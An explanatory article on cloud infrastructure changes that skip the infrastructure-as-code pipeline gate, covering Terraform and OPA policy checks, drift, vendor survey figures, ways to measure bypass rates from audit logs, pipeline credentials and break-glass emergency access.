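# Infrastructure changes made outside the deployment pipeline: drift, emergency access and AI agents with direct credentials

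## What does a pipeline gate check, and which changes never reach it?

Organisations that run software in the cloud rent their servers, networks, databases and storage from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. To change any of these, someone sends a request to the provider's programming interface, the cloud API. The provider checks that the sender's credentials permit the action, then creates, alters or deletes the resource.

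Many organisations prefer to have their engineers describe the infrastructure in text files rather than compose such requests by hand. A tool then works out which requests would make the cloud match the files. This is called infrastructure as code (IaC). The dominant tool is HashiCorp's Terraform. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) puts its market share at 62%. Unlike a click on a website, a change to a text file can be read before it takes effect, so colleagues can review it and a program can test it against the organisation's written rules. A pipeline gate is either of these checks when a change must pass it inside the deployment pipeline, the automated sequence of steps that takes a change from file to cloud.

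An out-of-band change is a change to live infrastructure by any route other than the pipeline. Examples include an engineer editing a setting on the provider's website, or a script or AI agent making a change with an access key. Pulumi, which sells an infrastructure-as-code tool, describes AI agents as a growing source of infrastructure changes. None of these changes requires a break-in, because the credentials are valid and the provider's systems are working as intended.

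### How a change passes the gate

Infrastructure has three states. The desired state is what the code declares. The recorded state is the state file, which lists the resources the tool manages and their last known settings. The live state is what exists in the cloud now. Yang and colleagues point out that no provider keeps the live state in one place. A tool has to query each resource separately, and it can query only the resources on its list.

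HashiCorp's hands-on tutorial *Detect infrastructure drift and enforce OPA policies* illustrates the whole process with an example. Administrators enter a private AWS network through a single server, which they log in to over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, on port 22. A security group, AWS's list of the traffic that may reach a server, allows connections on that port only from addresses in 192.80.0.0/16, which stands in for the organisation's own network. If someone changes that range to 0.0.0.0/0, anyone on the internet can try to log in.

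This configuration can let remote attackers into the servers, according to Datadog's *Security group with unrestricted access to SSH*. The CIS benchmark, a widely used security benchmark for AWS, recommends against it for port 22 and for port 3389, which is used for remote logins to Windows machines. Turbot's *Ensure no security groups allow ingress from 0.0.0.0/0* includes this recommendation.

Suppose an engineer wants to make the edit anyway because the restriction is in her way during a production incident. HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* recommends a team workflow in which she first changes the address range in a file on her own branch of the repository, then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her branch into the shared version.

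Terraform then computes a plan. It queries AWS for the live settings of every resource in the state file, compares them with the code, and lists what it would have to create, update or destroy to make them match. Before anything in the cloud changes, reviewers can read the plan next to the pull request and check whether it does what its author intended and whether this is a good time to apply it. Terraform computes the plan again after the merge, and HashiCorp advises the team to reread it, because another merge or a manual change since the review can alter the plan.

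The policy test comes next. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a program that evaluates rules against structured data, checks the plan, which Terraform exports as JSON, a standard text format. The tutorial's rule, which is a few lines long, finds the security groups among the planned changes, reads the inbound address ranges each group would have after the change, and denies the plan if any of them is 0.0.0.0/0.

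The coded rule differs from the one most people would state in words, "never open port 22 to the whole internet". It is broader because it contains no port number, so it would also reject a public web server on port 443. It is also narrower because it checks only one type of Terraform resource. An author can declare an opening as a separate resource, outside the definition of the security group, and a plan written that way would pass. HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift*, a companion tutorial, opens port 8080 to the whole internet this way.

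Other rules evaluate a plan as a whole. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* gives an example that assigns points to each change. Creating a server adds 1 point and deleting one adds 10. Creating an autoscaling group, a pool of servers that grows and shrinks with demand, adds 10 and deleting one adds 100. A plan gets automatic approval if it scores below 30 and doesn't change access permissions. A plan that creates one server and one group scores 11 and passes, while a plan that creates one server and three groups scores 31 and fails.

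A rule cannot test a value that the plan does not contain, and some values do not exist until the provider creates the resource. In Open Policy Agent's sample plan, the unknown values for a new server include its public IP address and the security groups attached to it. A rule about which security groups a server may have could not be checked at that stage.

Teams can configure what happens when a test fails. In HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service for running Terraform, an advisory policy warns the user and lets the run continue. According to HashiCorp's *Run states and stages*, a mandatory OPA policy pauses the run until somebody discards it or somebody with the right permission overrides the failure. Sentinel, HashiCorp's own policy system, also has a hard-mandatory level that ends the run outright. An override is not an out-of-band change, because the plan reached the gate and an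 authorised person let it through.

If the plan passes, a user with permission to apply it confirms, or HCP Terraform applies it automatically if the team has enabled that setting. Terraform then carries out the plan with the pipeline's own cloud credentials, after which desired, recorded and live state match. According to HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration*, Terraform locks the state file so that no other run can interfere, sends the requests to the cloud API, writes the new settings to the state file and releases the lock.

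### The same edit from the console

The engineer in the tutorial does not get that far. HCP Terraform evaluates her plan, the rule on public access fails, and the run stops. (A second rule fails as well. It bans deployments on Fridays, and HashiCorp has the reader set it to the current day so that there is something to see.)

So she opens the AWS console, Amazon's website for managing cloud resources. She finds the same security group, replaces the organisation's address range with 0.0.0.0/0 and saves. AWS accepts the edit, which opens port 22 to the internet.

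She left the rule unchanged, but it never ran because it checks Terraform plans and there was no plan.

Terraform is just one of several ways to change cloud infrastructure. It uses plug-ins to call each platform's API, as HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* explains, and the console, command-line tools and engineers' scripts call the API too. Yang and colleagues build their whole system on this observation. The OPA rule covers only one of these routes, so the security group's safety also depends on what the others allow. Providers can run their own checks on every incoming request, but those checks don't include a policy stored in the organisation's code repository.

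A change made through the pipeline and one made directly can produce the same result, but they may use different requests. Some HashiCorp customers found that a policy enforced by Azure blocked a change made with Terraform but allowed it through the Azure portal. HashiCorp's *Azure policy blocks Terraform apply while via the Azure Portal it works* explains that the two clients may send different data, sometimes over several calls.

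The gate does not catch the open port later, either. At the next run, Terraform reads the new address range from AWS and proposes to restore the old one. The OPA rule tests the range that would result from this change, which is the old, permitted one, so the plan passes. Applying the plan closes the port. If nobody runs Terraform for a month, the port can stay open that long unless a separate check alerts someone. HashiCorp sells a check that runs every 24 hours.

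### Other routes that miss the gate

Command-line tools can make the same changes as the console. In HashiCorp's companion tutorial, the reader runs three AWS commands. The first creates a security group, the second opens port 8080 in it to every address, and the third attaches it to a server that Terraform manages, replacing the group that allowed SSH. The server now has a public port and no SSH access, and no plan or policy test checked the change. A script can run the same commands unattended if it has direct credentials, meaning keys, tokens or roles that let their holder call the cloud API without going through the pipeline.

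Palo Alto Networks' *IaC Drift Detection scans* (2025) lists console edits, command-line overrides and API calls as changes that bypass code review, policy evaluation and audit controls. Including audit controls goes too far if the term covers the provider's own audit log. Yang and colleagues note that AWS CloudTrail and its equivalents record infrastructure changes whatever interface an engineer used, and their system depends on this logging. The organisation loses its chance to stop the change beforehand but still has evidence of it.

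Running Terraform from a laptop is a less obvious case, since the engineer is using the approved tool and editing the proper files. Whether the rule applies depends on where Terraform executes, which may not be the laptop. The engineer in the port 22 example types her command on her own machine, but HCP Terraform carries out the run on its own servers, so the rule can stop her. Teams can also switch a workspace (HCP Terraform's unit for one body of infrastructure) to local execution. According to HashiCorp's *Remote operations*, Sentinel enforcement is then unavailable and the service only stores the state file. HashiCorp's *Workspace settings* describes local mode the same way. If the laptop has cloud credentials, Terraform will apply whatever the files contain.

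Local execution can still include a gate. Some teams choose it because they run Terraform on their own build servers, where they can run an OPA test before the apply step. But that gate exists only in the team's build script, so anyone who has the files and the credentials can run Terraform without it.

Software also makes changes outside the pipeline, often with approval. An autoscaler, for example, adds servers when traffic rises. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage AWS Auto Scaling Groups*, the Terraform code specifies one server, so once the group has grown, the next plan proposes to shrink it back to one. If the group had reached five servers under heavy load, an engineer who applied an unrelated edit would cut it to one and might overload it. HashiCorp recommends telling Terraform to ignore that setting. Autoscaling hardly evades the gate, because the minimum size, maximum size and scaling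 rule can all be set in reviewed code, which keeps the autoscaler within a range the reviewers approved.

Other automated changes are harder to count as approved in advance. Pulumi mentions managed services that replace secrets and certificates on their own schedule, security scanners that add tags to resources, and cost-saving tools that resize servers. A cost-saving tool with its own credentials can resize a production server without anyone reviewing that particular change.

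Azure Policy, Microsoft's provider-side rule system, can alter a change after it has passed the pipeline gate. A rule with the "modify" effect rewrites a request before the service that owns the resource processes it. One example in Microsoft's documentation sets a resource's "environment" tag to "Test" even if the requester supplied another value, and another turns off public access to a storage account. If the code sets the tag to "Production", the live tag will be "Test" after every apply, and every later plan will show the same difference. For existing resources that don't match the rule, Azure instead marks them as non-compliant, and a separate remediation task with its own identity can alter them afterwards.

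### Why engineers use these routes

Yang and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and AWS, interviewed a major cloud provider about when engineers bypass IaC. They report three situations and stress that the changes are often valid.

Incident response comes first. When production is failing, engineers need the fix to take effect immediately, and they turn to faster tools that call the API directly, such as AWS Systems Manager Automation or Azure Sentinel playbooks. The structure of a gated run makes this easy to understand. In HCP Terraform a run waits until every earlier run in the same workspace has finished, and each outside system that the team has wired into the run gets ten minutes to report back, according to HashiCorp. Those are reasonable delays on an ordinary Tuesday. During an outage they are not. (Many organisations have a formal procedure for emergency access, which is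 a subject in itself.)

An engineer tuning performance may try many values to find the right scaling factor. Each trial takes one click in a dashboard, but with IaC it means writing and deploying code. HashiCorp concedes that once Terraform runs in a shared environment, its own recommended workflow of committing a change and waiting for the pipeline is often too slow to serve as a feedback loop while someone is still writing the code.

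Interviewees also described live debugging, in which engineers switch on extra logging or tracing, or set up a temporary dashboard. IaC tools offer little support for this. In all three situations, the trouble starts when nobody copies the changes that remain back into the code.

These interviews cover a single provider, and they explain why engineers bypass the pipeline but don't measure how often it happens. The reasons are still believable, and other writers add more ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues observe that adding a tag directly takes one API call, whereas adding it in code means finding the module that describes the server and editing the right place. Pulumi describes people who fix a problem without realising that IaC manages the resource, and developers who need an option that the organisation's code does not expose. HashiCorp's *How Drift Detection Helps Maintain a Secure Infrastructure*,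 written by a chief information security officer, starts with the simplest cause, which is that not everyone in an organisation uses the established workflow.

Hardly any of these people are trying to evade a rule, though HashiCorp's fictional engineer is. Tightening the gate's rules would therefore do little to prevent most out-of-band changes, and it might cause more of them if it slowed the pipeline.

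Some resources were never defined in code. An engineer may create a subnet or a storage bucket in the console and leave it there. HashiCorp's security officer warns that creating one resource can also create associated resources that nobody thinks to record. Resources that exist in the cloud but have no entry in the state file are called unmanaged. As long as they stay unmanaged, every change to them is out-of-band, because there is no file to edit and so no plan for a gate to test.

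### Out-of-band changes and drift

An out-of-band change is an event, defined by the route it took, while drift is a condition in which the live infrastructure differs from what the code specifies. Either can occur without the other, so the distinction matters to anyone who wants to count them. Yang and colleagues blur it in passing when they gloss drift as "non-IaC changes".

After running the three AWS commands, HashiCorp's reader asks Terraform to report any changes made outside its control. The report lists one changed resource, the server, which now has a different security group attached. The new group and the rule that opens it to the world are not listed as resources, because the state file has no entry for them. If the reader had attached the group to a server that Terraform does not manage, the report would have been empty. Terraform deliberately refreshes only the resources it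 manages so that it can coexist with other tools and manual work, according to HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*, an older guide that the company keeps online for historical purposes.

An engineer can edit the file, apply it from her laptop and then commit the edit to the shared repository. The code, state file and cloud then all agree, so even a perfect drift detector would find nothing, although the change took effect without a policy test.

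Drift can also arise when everyone has followed the process. Terraform does not roll back an apply that fails halfway. It records the steps that succeeded, releases the lock and exits, and the infrastructure may be in an invalid state until someone fixes the cause and applies again. In its tutorial, HashiCorp triggers such a failure by deleting a storage bucket outside Terraform, but the common causes it lists include network errors, resource limits and bugs in Terraform itself. These can occur without anyone bypassing the pipeline, as can a server failing or terminating, which HashiCorp's older guide counts as drift.

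Changes to provider defaults are harder to classify. Engineers often leave a setting out of the code because the provider's default suits them. If the provider later changes that default, the live setting can differ from what the engineers intended even though no one touched the resource. The change may also go unreported, because HCP Terraform's drift detection covers only the attributes that the code sets. HashiCorp therefore advises specifying every critical setting in the code, even where the default would do.

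Pulumi uses the word drift only for a gap between the live state and the recorded state, which excludes pending changes, meaning code edits that nobody has deployed yet. Under that definition, a half-finished apply looks more like a pending change than like drift once the tool has recorded the changes it completed. A wider definition counts any gap between the live infrastructure and the code, and it is better for an engineer who wants to know whether she can trust her files.

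Neither definition depends on the route a change took, so the number of drifted resources is a poor measure of how often people bypass the gate. That count includes drift from failed applies and autoscaling, and it misses new security groups created outside the code and laptop runs that leave the code and resources matching. The provider's audit log is a better source because it records each call and the client that made it.

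## How often do real infrastructure changes skip the gate?

No published figure gives a general answer. Most of the percentages that seem to answer the question count organisations or resources rather than changes.

Different measures can give very different results for the same company. A hypothetical company makes 2,000 infrastructure changes in one month, 40 of them by hand in the provider's console. Its bypass rate, the share of changes that did not pass the pipeline gate, is 2%. It also runs 3,000 cloud resources, of which 600 appear nowhere in its code, so 20% of its resources are unmanaged. A researcher counting the companies that made any manual change that month would include this one, along with any company that has no pipeline and does everything by hand.

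Knowing one of these numbers isn't enough to work out the others. A forgotten server that nobody touches counts toward the unmanaged share every month but doesn't affect the bypass rate. A company that defines every resource in code can still patch half of them by hand.

### What Datadog found in the audit logs

The best evidence on how many organisations make manual changes comes from Datadog, whose monitoring products collect data from thousands of cloud environments. The 2024 edition of Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* reported that at least 38% of organisations on AWS had deployed workloads or taken sensitive actions by hand in the AWS console, including in production, within a 14-day window. The 2025 edition repeated the count and reported the same figure. By then, 80% of organisations on AWS used at least one IaC tool; 59% used Terraform and 57% used CloudFormation, Amazon's own tool.

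If the 80% of organisations that use IaC and the 38% that make console changes are shares of the same group, at least 18% of that group do both. Datadog mentions this overlap but doesn't quantify it. The overlap matters because a console change can only skip the gate in an organisation that has a pipeline.

To get the 38%, Datadog searched AWS CloudTrail for nine types of event, including launching a server, adding an inbound rule to a security group, and creating a private network, a database, a cluster or a login key. It then kept only the events that came from the console, citing a method by security blogger Arkadiy Tetelman. In *Detecting Manual AWS Console Actions*, Tetelman (2019) used the user agent, a short text that identifies a client program, to help recognise console activity.

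The last condition is the strictest. Datadog counted an organisation only if at least one of the nine events appeared in every AWS account that the organisation monitors with Datadog. Companies commonly keep separate accounts for testing and production, and Datadog did not try to tell them apart. It assumed that every organisation monitors at least one production account, so finding events in every account would mean finding at least one in production.

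This rule excludes organisations that should be counted. A company with ten accounts might have engineers who edit production in the console every day, but it would be excluded if just one account, such as an unused archive, had no console changes in those two weeks.

The list of events has a similar effect, because eight of the nine create or register something new and the ninth opens inbound access. An engineer who resizes a database, deletes a server or widens a colleague's permissions triggers none of them. Yet the performance tuning that Yang and colleagues heard about in interviews adjusts existing resources.

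Datadog's method probably also misses some console activity. In *Detecting Manual AWS Actions*, Tetelman (2024) called his own earlier approach misguided because a hand-made list of user agents would never cover the whole console or keep up with changes to it. His proposed replacement depends on one employer's login setup, so Datadog could hardly have applied it across thousands of customers.

For all these reasons, 38% is a lower bound on console use among Datadog's customers, assuming that each has connected a production account. A company that connected only a test account, to try the product, for example, would count as changing production by hand even if it had changed only that account. Datadog gives no estimate of how common this is. It probably inflates the figure by less than the omissions reduce it, but that is a guess.

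The count leaves out changes made by scripts or from the command line. The second AWS command in HashiCorp's drift tutorial, which opened port 8080 to every address, produces one of Datadog's nine events, but the console filter discards it because it comes from a command line. The filter would also discard the same call from a scheduled script or an AI agent with an access key. Datadog identified IaC tools by their user agents, so an engineer who runs Terraform from her laptop without any policy test counts towards the 80%.

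The 38% also can't be converted into a rate per change. One login key created by hand in each account is enough to put an organisation in that group, whether its pipeline made ten changes in the period or 50,000.

Both editions found manual changes in 38% of organisations, but the first covered 14 days and the second covered all of March 2025. A longer window gives each organisation more chances to be counted, so the unchanged percentage may mean that manual changes had become somewhat rarer. It may also mean that the organisations making manual changes make them every week, in which case the window hardly matters. A longer window can't explain the rise in IaC use from just over 71% to 80%, because the later edition measured it over a month and the earlier one over seven weeks.

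Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) covers vulnerable libraries, outdated dependencies and the software supply chain, but includes no count of IaC use or console changes. That leaves two data points, the newer from March 2025.

### What the vendors' surveys measure

Surveys can cover practices that one provider's log does not record. All the available surveys come from companies that sell a fix for the problem they asked about, or from an organisation that such a company paid.

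Firefly, which sells software that finds cloud resources missing from code and writes code for them, reported in *The State of IaC 2025* (2025) that 89% of respondents had adopted IaC and only 6% had complete coverage. This is about the closest the surveys come to measuring the share of resources outside code, but it isn't very close because the percentages count respondents. The 83% who had adopted IaC without complete coverage could include companies with anywhere from 10% to 99% of their resources in code.

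Firefly describes its sample as "hundreds of professionals". On the survey form, *2025 State of Infrastructure as Code* (2025), Firefly offered respondents entry into a raffle for a games console and said it would combine their answers with data on the use of its own product. Respondents are likely to have cared about the subject already, and some may be Firefly's customers.

In the following year's survey, 48% of teams said they make out-of-band changes to production several times a week, through the console, the command line or other manual means (Firefly, 2026). Unlike Datadog's count, this figure covers more than the console and includes a frequency. But the survey doesn't report how many changes the same teams send through the pipeline, so it can't show what share of changes skip it. Three manual changes a week are 30% of the total for a team that makes ten changes a week, but 0.3% for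 a team that makes a thousand.

Firefly's figures also need care. Its blog says 46% of teams run AI for infrastructure automation in production or advanced pilots, while the landing page, Firefly's *The State of IaC 2026* (2026), says 44% do so in production or pilots. On the blog, 35% of respondents tied drift to multiple costly incidents in production, while on the landing page a third tied it to one. These differences are small, but they make the second digit of each percentage unreliable. More awkwardly, the blog puts 83% of teams in a single group that gates its workflows on human approvals, runs scripts by hand or makes changes manually, even though insisting on human approval is the opposite of editing production in the console.

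Pulumi's *State of Agentic Infrastructure 2026* (2026) discloses more about its sample of 510 platform, DevOps and product engineers, about two thirds of them at software companies. Pulumi asked how they handle policy and compliance in their infrastructure pipeline. Manual review or approval gates were the most common answer (61%), followed by policy-as-code in the pipeline (automated tests like the OPA rule on port 22), at 54%. Fewer chose "manual process" (41%) or scanning only after deployment (33%), and 4% had no formal process. The percentages add up to 193%, so respondents could evidently pick several answers.

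These percentages describe which gates exist but don't measure how many changes go through them. The engineer who opened port 22 in the console works for an organisation that could truthfully tick the box for policy-as-code. If the 33% of respondents meant "only" literally, a third of the sample checks nothing before a change takes effect.

Pulumi also asked about AI agents, and some 62% of respondents let agents change production with approval, while another 19% let them do so autonomously. The question did not specify how the changes reach production. An engineer can approve an agent's change by merging its pull request, or by pressing a key in a terminal where the agent is using her AWS credentials. Only the merge sends the change through the pipeline gate. Pulumi has a commercial interest here too, since it sells an infrastructure agent that waits for approval before changing production.

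All these percentages are best treated as rough, because two vendors' surveys from the same year differed by 29 points on nearly the same question. In Pulumi's survey, 63% of respondents said they trust AI agents to make changes to production. In Firefly's, only 34% would trust agents to make such changes autonomously, even with guardrails. The word "autonomously" may explain part of the difference, and differences between the samples may explain another part.

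In an online survey of 515 IT and security professionals in May 2026, 48% described their security policy changes as mostly or fully manual, and only 9% of enterprises had fully integrated security policy into their development and deployment workflows. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, published the results in *Legacy Operating Models Can't Keep Pace With IT Complexity* (2026). AlgoSec, which sells software for automating security policy, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and the alliance's analysts interpreted the results.

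The 48% matches Firefly's figure only by coincidence, since the two measure different things. The alliance asked how people carry out changes to security policies, and its respondents work across clouds and their own data centres. A manual change can still have a gate, as when an administrator types in a firewall rule that two colleagues approved on a ticket. The 9% is more informative, because it suggests that for most of these organisations a pipeline gate covers security policy only in part, if at all.

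### Studies that count changes

Calculating a bypass rate requires the total number of changes in a period and the route each one took. Research on large networks comes closest to providing both.

*Management Plane Analytics* (Gember-Jacobson, Wu and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 850 networks belonging to one large online service provider over 17 months from August 2013. The researchers compared successive copies of each device's configuration and counted any difference as a change. Each copy came with the login used to make it. They classed a change as automated if the provider's user directory listed that login as a special account, and as manual otherwise.

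Automation accounted for more than half of the changes each month in 41% of the networks, and more than a quarter in 81%. The automated share ranged from about 10% to 70%, although the provider managed all the networks under the same documented best practices. Busier networks were only slightly more automated than quiet ones (correlation 0.23).

In the other 59% of networks, people made at least half of the changes by hand. That overstates the manual share somewhat because, as the study acknowledges, it counted scripts running under an engineer's ordinary login as manual. The login indicates whether a person or a program made a change but not whether anyone had reviewed it, so the study measures the share of manual changes but not the bypass rate. It also predates much of today's IaC practice and covers routers, switches and load balancers rather than calls to a cloud API.

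*RoutingBench* (2026) gives more recent figures for configuration changes in a global cloud network, covering one week of February 2025. The daily rates add up to about 43 changes a day, or some 300 in the week. About 71% of them concerned device metadata and templates, such as adding a device or an address range, and 8.3% concerned packet filtering, which includes firewall rules. The paper breaks the changes down only by type, so it doesn't show how many of the three or four filtering changes a day went through a review.

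Facebook probably had the data to calculate how often engineers bypassed Robotron, its network management system. *Robotron*, a paper on the system, reports an average of 12.46 changes a week on backbone devices and 2.53 on devices in data centres and at the network's edge. The system also compared each device's running configuration with the intended one and usually detected a discrepancy within minutes. Engineers did sometimes configure devices by hand instead, but *Robotron* reports only that this happened "occasionally", without giving a figure.

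*How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley and Bird, 2022) describes how a team of reliability engineers at Google ranked the permitted ways of changing production, with full automation at the top and emergency access at the bottom. Within a year of the team starting to enforce the ranking, its manual production access fell by half. Without the starting number, we can't tell whether that means a fall from 40% of changes to 20%, or from 2% to 1%. The manual access counted here is also fairly strictly controlled. A colleague has to approve the exact command, which the engineer may then run once, so a person still reviews these changes even though they skip the pipeline gate.

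In an earlier Google talk, *Zero Touch Prod*, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) estimated that Google could have prevented or softened about 13% of the outages they considered by letting people change production only through checked tools or an audited emergency route. This figure is a share of outages, so it doesn't measure how often changes bypass the pipeline. They also suggested that an organisation track how often its staff use emergency procedures when there is no emergency, and that advice is more useful here.

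The 372 drift cases in the evaluation by Yang and colleagues don't show how often drift occurs in practice either. They took typical tasks from authoritative examples of cloud operations and introduced the drift themselves to test their repair system.

The general bypass rate is unknown. Many organisations with IaC tools also change production by hand, but nobody has published what share of their changes is manual.

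### How an organisation can measure its own rate

An organisation can find most of the data it needs in its own audit log, without waiting for such a study. Few organisations seem to track even simpler measures. *Survey Surfaces Rise in IT Incidents Attributable to AI Coding Tools* reports that only 15% of respondents to a survey by Spacelift, another vendor of infrastructure tools, tracked how much AI-generated infrastructure code moves through their pipelines.

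The first step is to pick out the calls that changed something, leaving out failed calls. CloudTrail labels each event as read-only or not, but Tetelman found that AWS gets some of these labels wrong. For example, opening a page of payment preferences can be logged as a change. He therefore ignores more than a hundred types of event. Some of them do change something, such as opening a support case or deleting a stored file, but he leaves them out because nobody would put them in Terraform or because they are too common to be worth an alert. Each organisation has to decide for itself which events to ignore, and its choice will affect the rate.

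The next step is to sort calls by origin. In an example from AWS, the user agent in the CloudTrail event is "aws-internal" for calls from the console and "aws-cli" for calls from the command line. Datadog found that Azure's activity log doesn't record the user agent, so Azure customers can't sort calls this way.

Tetelman now identifies manual changes by who made them. His employer let staff reach AWS only through Okta, a login service, and set Okta to name every session after the employee's email address. If a session's name ends in the company's domain, any change made from it counts as manual, whatever tool the employee used. He says this catches every manual change, with one loophole. Some employees can switch to a second role and choose a new session name that omits their email address. A second alert fires when that happens.

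His rule was meant to find employees, so it misses some calls that a bypass rate should count. For example, it misses a script with its own role, because the script's session name contains no email address. It is safer to identify the calls that the pipeline made and treat everything else as outside it until someone has explained it. An AI agent that borrows an engineer's session will look like the engineer, which is a serious problem for an investigator but doesn't affect this rate, since both are outside the pipeline. Elastic's *AWS Sensitive IAM Operations Performed via CloudShell* explains that AWS CloudShell offers a command line inside the console. Its calls also count as outside the pipeline, whichever of the two labels they receive.

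An organisation should identify pipeline calls by the pipeline's role rather than by the tool, because Terraform's calls carry the same tool name whether it runs on a laptop or in the pipeline. Someone who has copied the pipeline's long-lived key can still make calls under that role, so a careful organisation would also match the calls against its record of pipeline runs.

Suppose that an organisation has done all this for one week and has 1,000 changing calls left. The numbers are invented.

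| Origin | Changing calls | Runs or sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline role | 700 | 35 |
| Autoscaler | 180 | not counted |
| Console | 90 | 15 |
| Command line | 30 | 10 |

The console and the command line together accounted for 120 of the 1,000 calls, a bypass rate of 12%. This rate treats the autoscaler's 180 calls as legitimate, on the assumption that reviewed code sets the autoscaler's limits. Counting every call outside the pipeline as a bypass would raise the rate to 30%.

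A third option is to leave the autoscaler out of the total as well, which makes the rate 120 out of 820, or 14.6%. This rate is better for tracking changes over time, because the number of autoscaler calls depends on traffic. If a busy week brought 1,180 of them instead of 180, the first calculation would give 120 out of 2,000, halving the rate to 6% even though nobody had changed how they work.

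An organisation that copied Datadog's approach and looked only for console activity would find the 90 console calls and miss the other 30. Assuming that every call made with the pipeline role came from the pipeline could cause a larger error. If 40 of the 700 calls matched no recorded pipeline run, because an engineer had used the role from her laptop, the number of bypassing calls would rise to 160 and the rate excluding the autoscaler's calls to 19.5%.

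### Calls or sessions?

Another drawback of counting calls is that one change can involve several of them. Permiso, a security company, points out that a command in a cloud command-line tool mostly produces one event in the log, whereas a single click in the AWS console can produce a long list of them. The first filter removes the many events that only read data, but others remain. For example, an engineer who launches one server through the console's wizard may also create a security group and an inbound rule, and each of these is a changing call.

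The pipeline also makes many calls for one decision. A reviewer approves a plan once, and Terraform may then send twenty requests to carry it out. In the table, the 700 pipeline calls come from 35 runs, and the 120 manual calls come from 25 sessions. If each run or session counts as one change, 25 of 60 changes (41.7%) bypassed the gate, compared with 14.6% of calls in the same log.

Counting by session does not always raise the rate. If one engineer had made all 90 console calls during one long outage, and a colleague helping her had made all 30 command-line calls, there would be two manual sessions and 35 runs, for a rate of 5.4%.

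Gember-Jacobson and colleagues had the same problem with networks, where one intended change can touch many devices. They grouped changes on different devices in the same network into one event if they fell within five minutes of each other, because operators said they finish most related changes in that time. An organisation could group cloud calls the same way, which would help where one all-day session contains several unrelated pieces of work. However, if two engineers happen to be working at the same time, their separate changes can be counted as one event.

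Sessions or grouped events seem the better unit for comparison with a pipeline, since each run passes through the gate once, however many requests it makes. Calls are easier to count and leave less room for dispute. Either unit works if the organisation uses it consistently and publishes it with the rate.

Neither unit reflects what the change was. Fifty console edits to tags weigh more in both counts than one call that opens port 22 to the internet. An organisation worried about exposure could therefore calculate a separate rate for the calls that matter most to it. If 20 calls in the invented week added inbound rules to security groups, and 12 of these came from the console, the bypass rate for that kind of change would be 60%.

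## How is direct access restricted, and how does emergency access work?

An organisation can lower its bypass rate by removing the credentials that allow direct changes. Engineers usually get read-only access to production, so they can view settings in the console but can't change them. Only the pipeline has a role with write access. With read-only access, the engineer who wanted to open port 22 could still find the security group in the AWS console after her plan failed, but AWS would refuse her edit.

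Czapiński and Wolafka use a calculation to argue for such limits. They assume that 14 people share the on-call duty for a service, so 100 services need 1,400 people with potentially dangerous access. If each person has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one such outage is just under 1.4% for one team of 14 (1 − 0.999^14) and about 75% for all 1,400 people (1 − 0.999^1400).

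The 0.1% figure is invented, and the formula treats mistakes as independent. Reviewers can also miss a bad change that goes through the pipeline, so restricting direct access reduces the risk only to the extent that the pipeline's checks catch mistakes people would otherwise make directly.

The restriction also has an obvious hole. Somebody has to administer the permissions, and a person who can edit the pipeline's role, or the list of those who may use it, can get write access in two steps. (Limits set above the individual account can narrow this.)

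### Where the pipeline keeps its key

Ideally, the pipeline stores no key. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running build and deployment jobs, can use OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. When a deployment job starts, GitHub issues it a signed token that identifies the repository and branch. The job sends the token to AWS, which checks the signature, compares the repository and branch with the conditions on the pipeline's role, and returns temporary credentials that last an hour by default. An engineer who runs the same script on her laptop gets no token from GitHub and therefore no credentials.

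In the older method, someone creates an IAM user (a permanent AWS identity), generates an access key for it and stores the key in GitHub. The key works until somebody revokes it, and from any machine unless the organisation has restricted it by network address. Anyone who copies it to a laptop can use the pipeline's permissions without going through its checks.

Both methods are common. Datadog found in 2025 that 63% of organisations using AWS with GitHub Actions used OIDC, up from 58% a year earlier. The share using long-lived keys fell from 63% to 58% over the same period, so at least 21% used both. Some of these may have moved nearly all their deployments to OIDC and kept only one old key, but a single key with write access is enough to bypass the gate.

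Datadog counted an organisation as using long-lived keys if CloudTrail showed calls made with an IAM user's key from a GitHub Actions network address. This method misses pipelines that use such keys on the organisation's own build servers. It also doesn't show what the keys could do, and some may only be able to upload files to a storage bucket.

The same comparison of addresses can help an organisation detect a copied key. If a call made with the pipeline's key comes from an address outside GitHub's range, somebody has probably copied the key. However, a thief could evade this check by running a job on GitHub Actions, because the calls would then come from the expected range.

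How well OIDC restricts access depends on the conditions attached to the role. If those conditions accept any branch of the repository, an engineer can push an unreviewed branch whose job can assume the write role in AWS. A job can also leak its temporary credentials, which work until they expire.

### Breaking the glass, step by step

If only the pipeline can change infrastructure, the organisation needs another way in when the pipeline or the login system fails. Engineers call this break-glass access, after fire alarms behind a pane of glass. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues), a chapter of Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), defines it as emergency access that bypasses the authorisation system completely.

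AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* gives the example of a company whose identity provider, the service its staff use to log in, is down for four hours. During the outage, customer traffic rises sharply and someone has to raise the upper limit on a production autoscaling group.

The company does most of the work of setting up emergency access in advance, because the AWS interfaces for creating roles may be unavailable during an emergency. It sets up a separate AWS account that nobody uses in normal operation, creates emergency roles in it, and creates matching roles in the production accounts. An organisation-wide rule prevents anyone in the production accounts from deleting or altering the matching roles. AWS's *How to plan your access model* suggests choosing carefully which accounts get emergency access, since production accounts probably need it but test accounts may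 not.

When logins fail, the identity administrators check the primary and standby providers. If both are down, they declare an emergency. One of a small group of emergency administrators requests access, and a colleague or manager approves it, with substitutes available at night.

AWS recommends handling emergency access requests in the company's existing ticket system. But staff may log in to that system through the same identity provider, so it could become unavailable when the provider fails. AWS lists such shared dependence as a common mistake, so the company needs a second way to request and approve access, even if it is only a telephone list.

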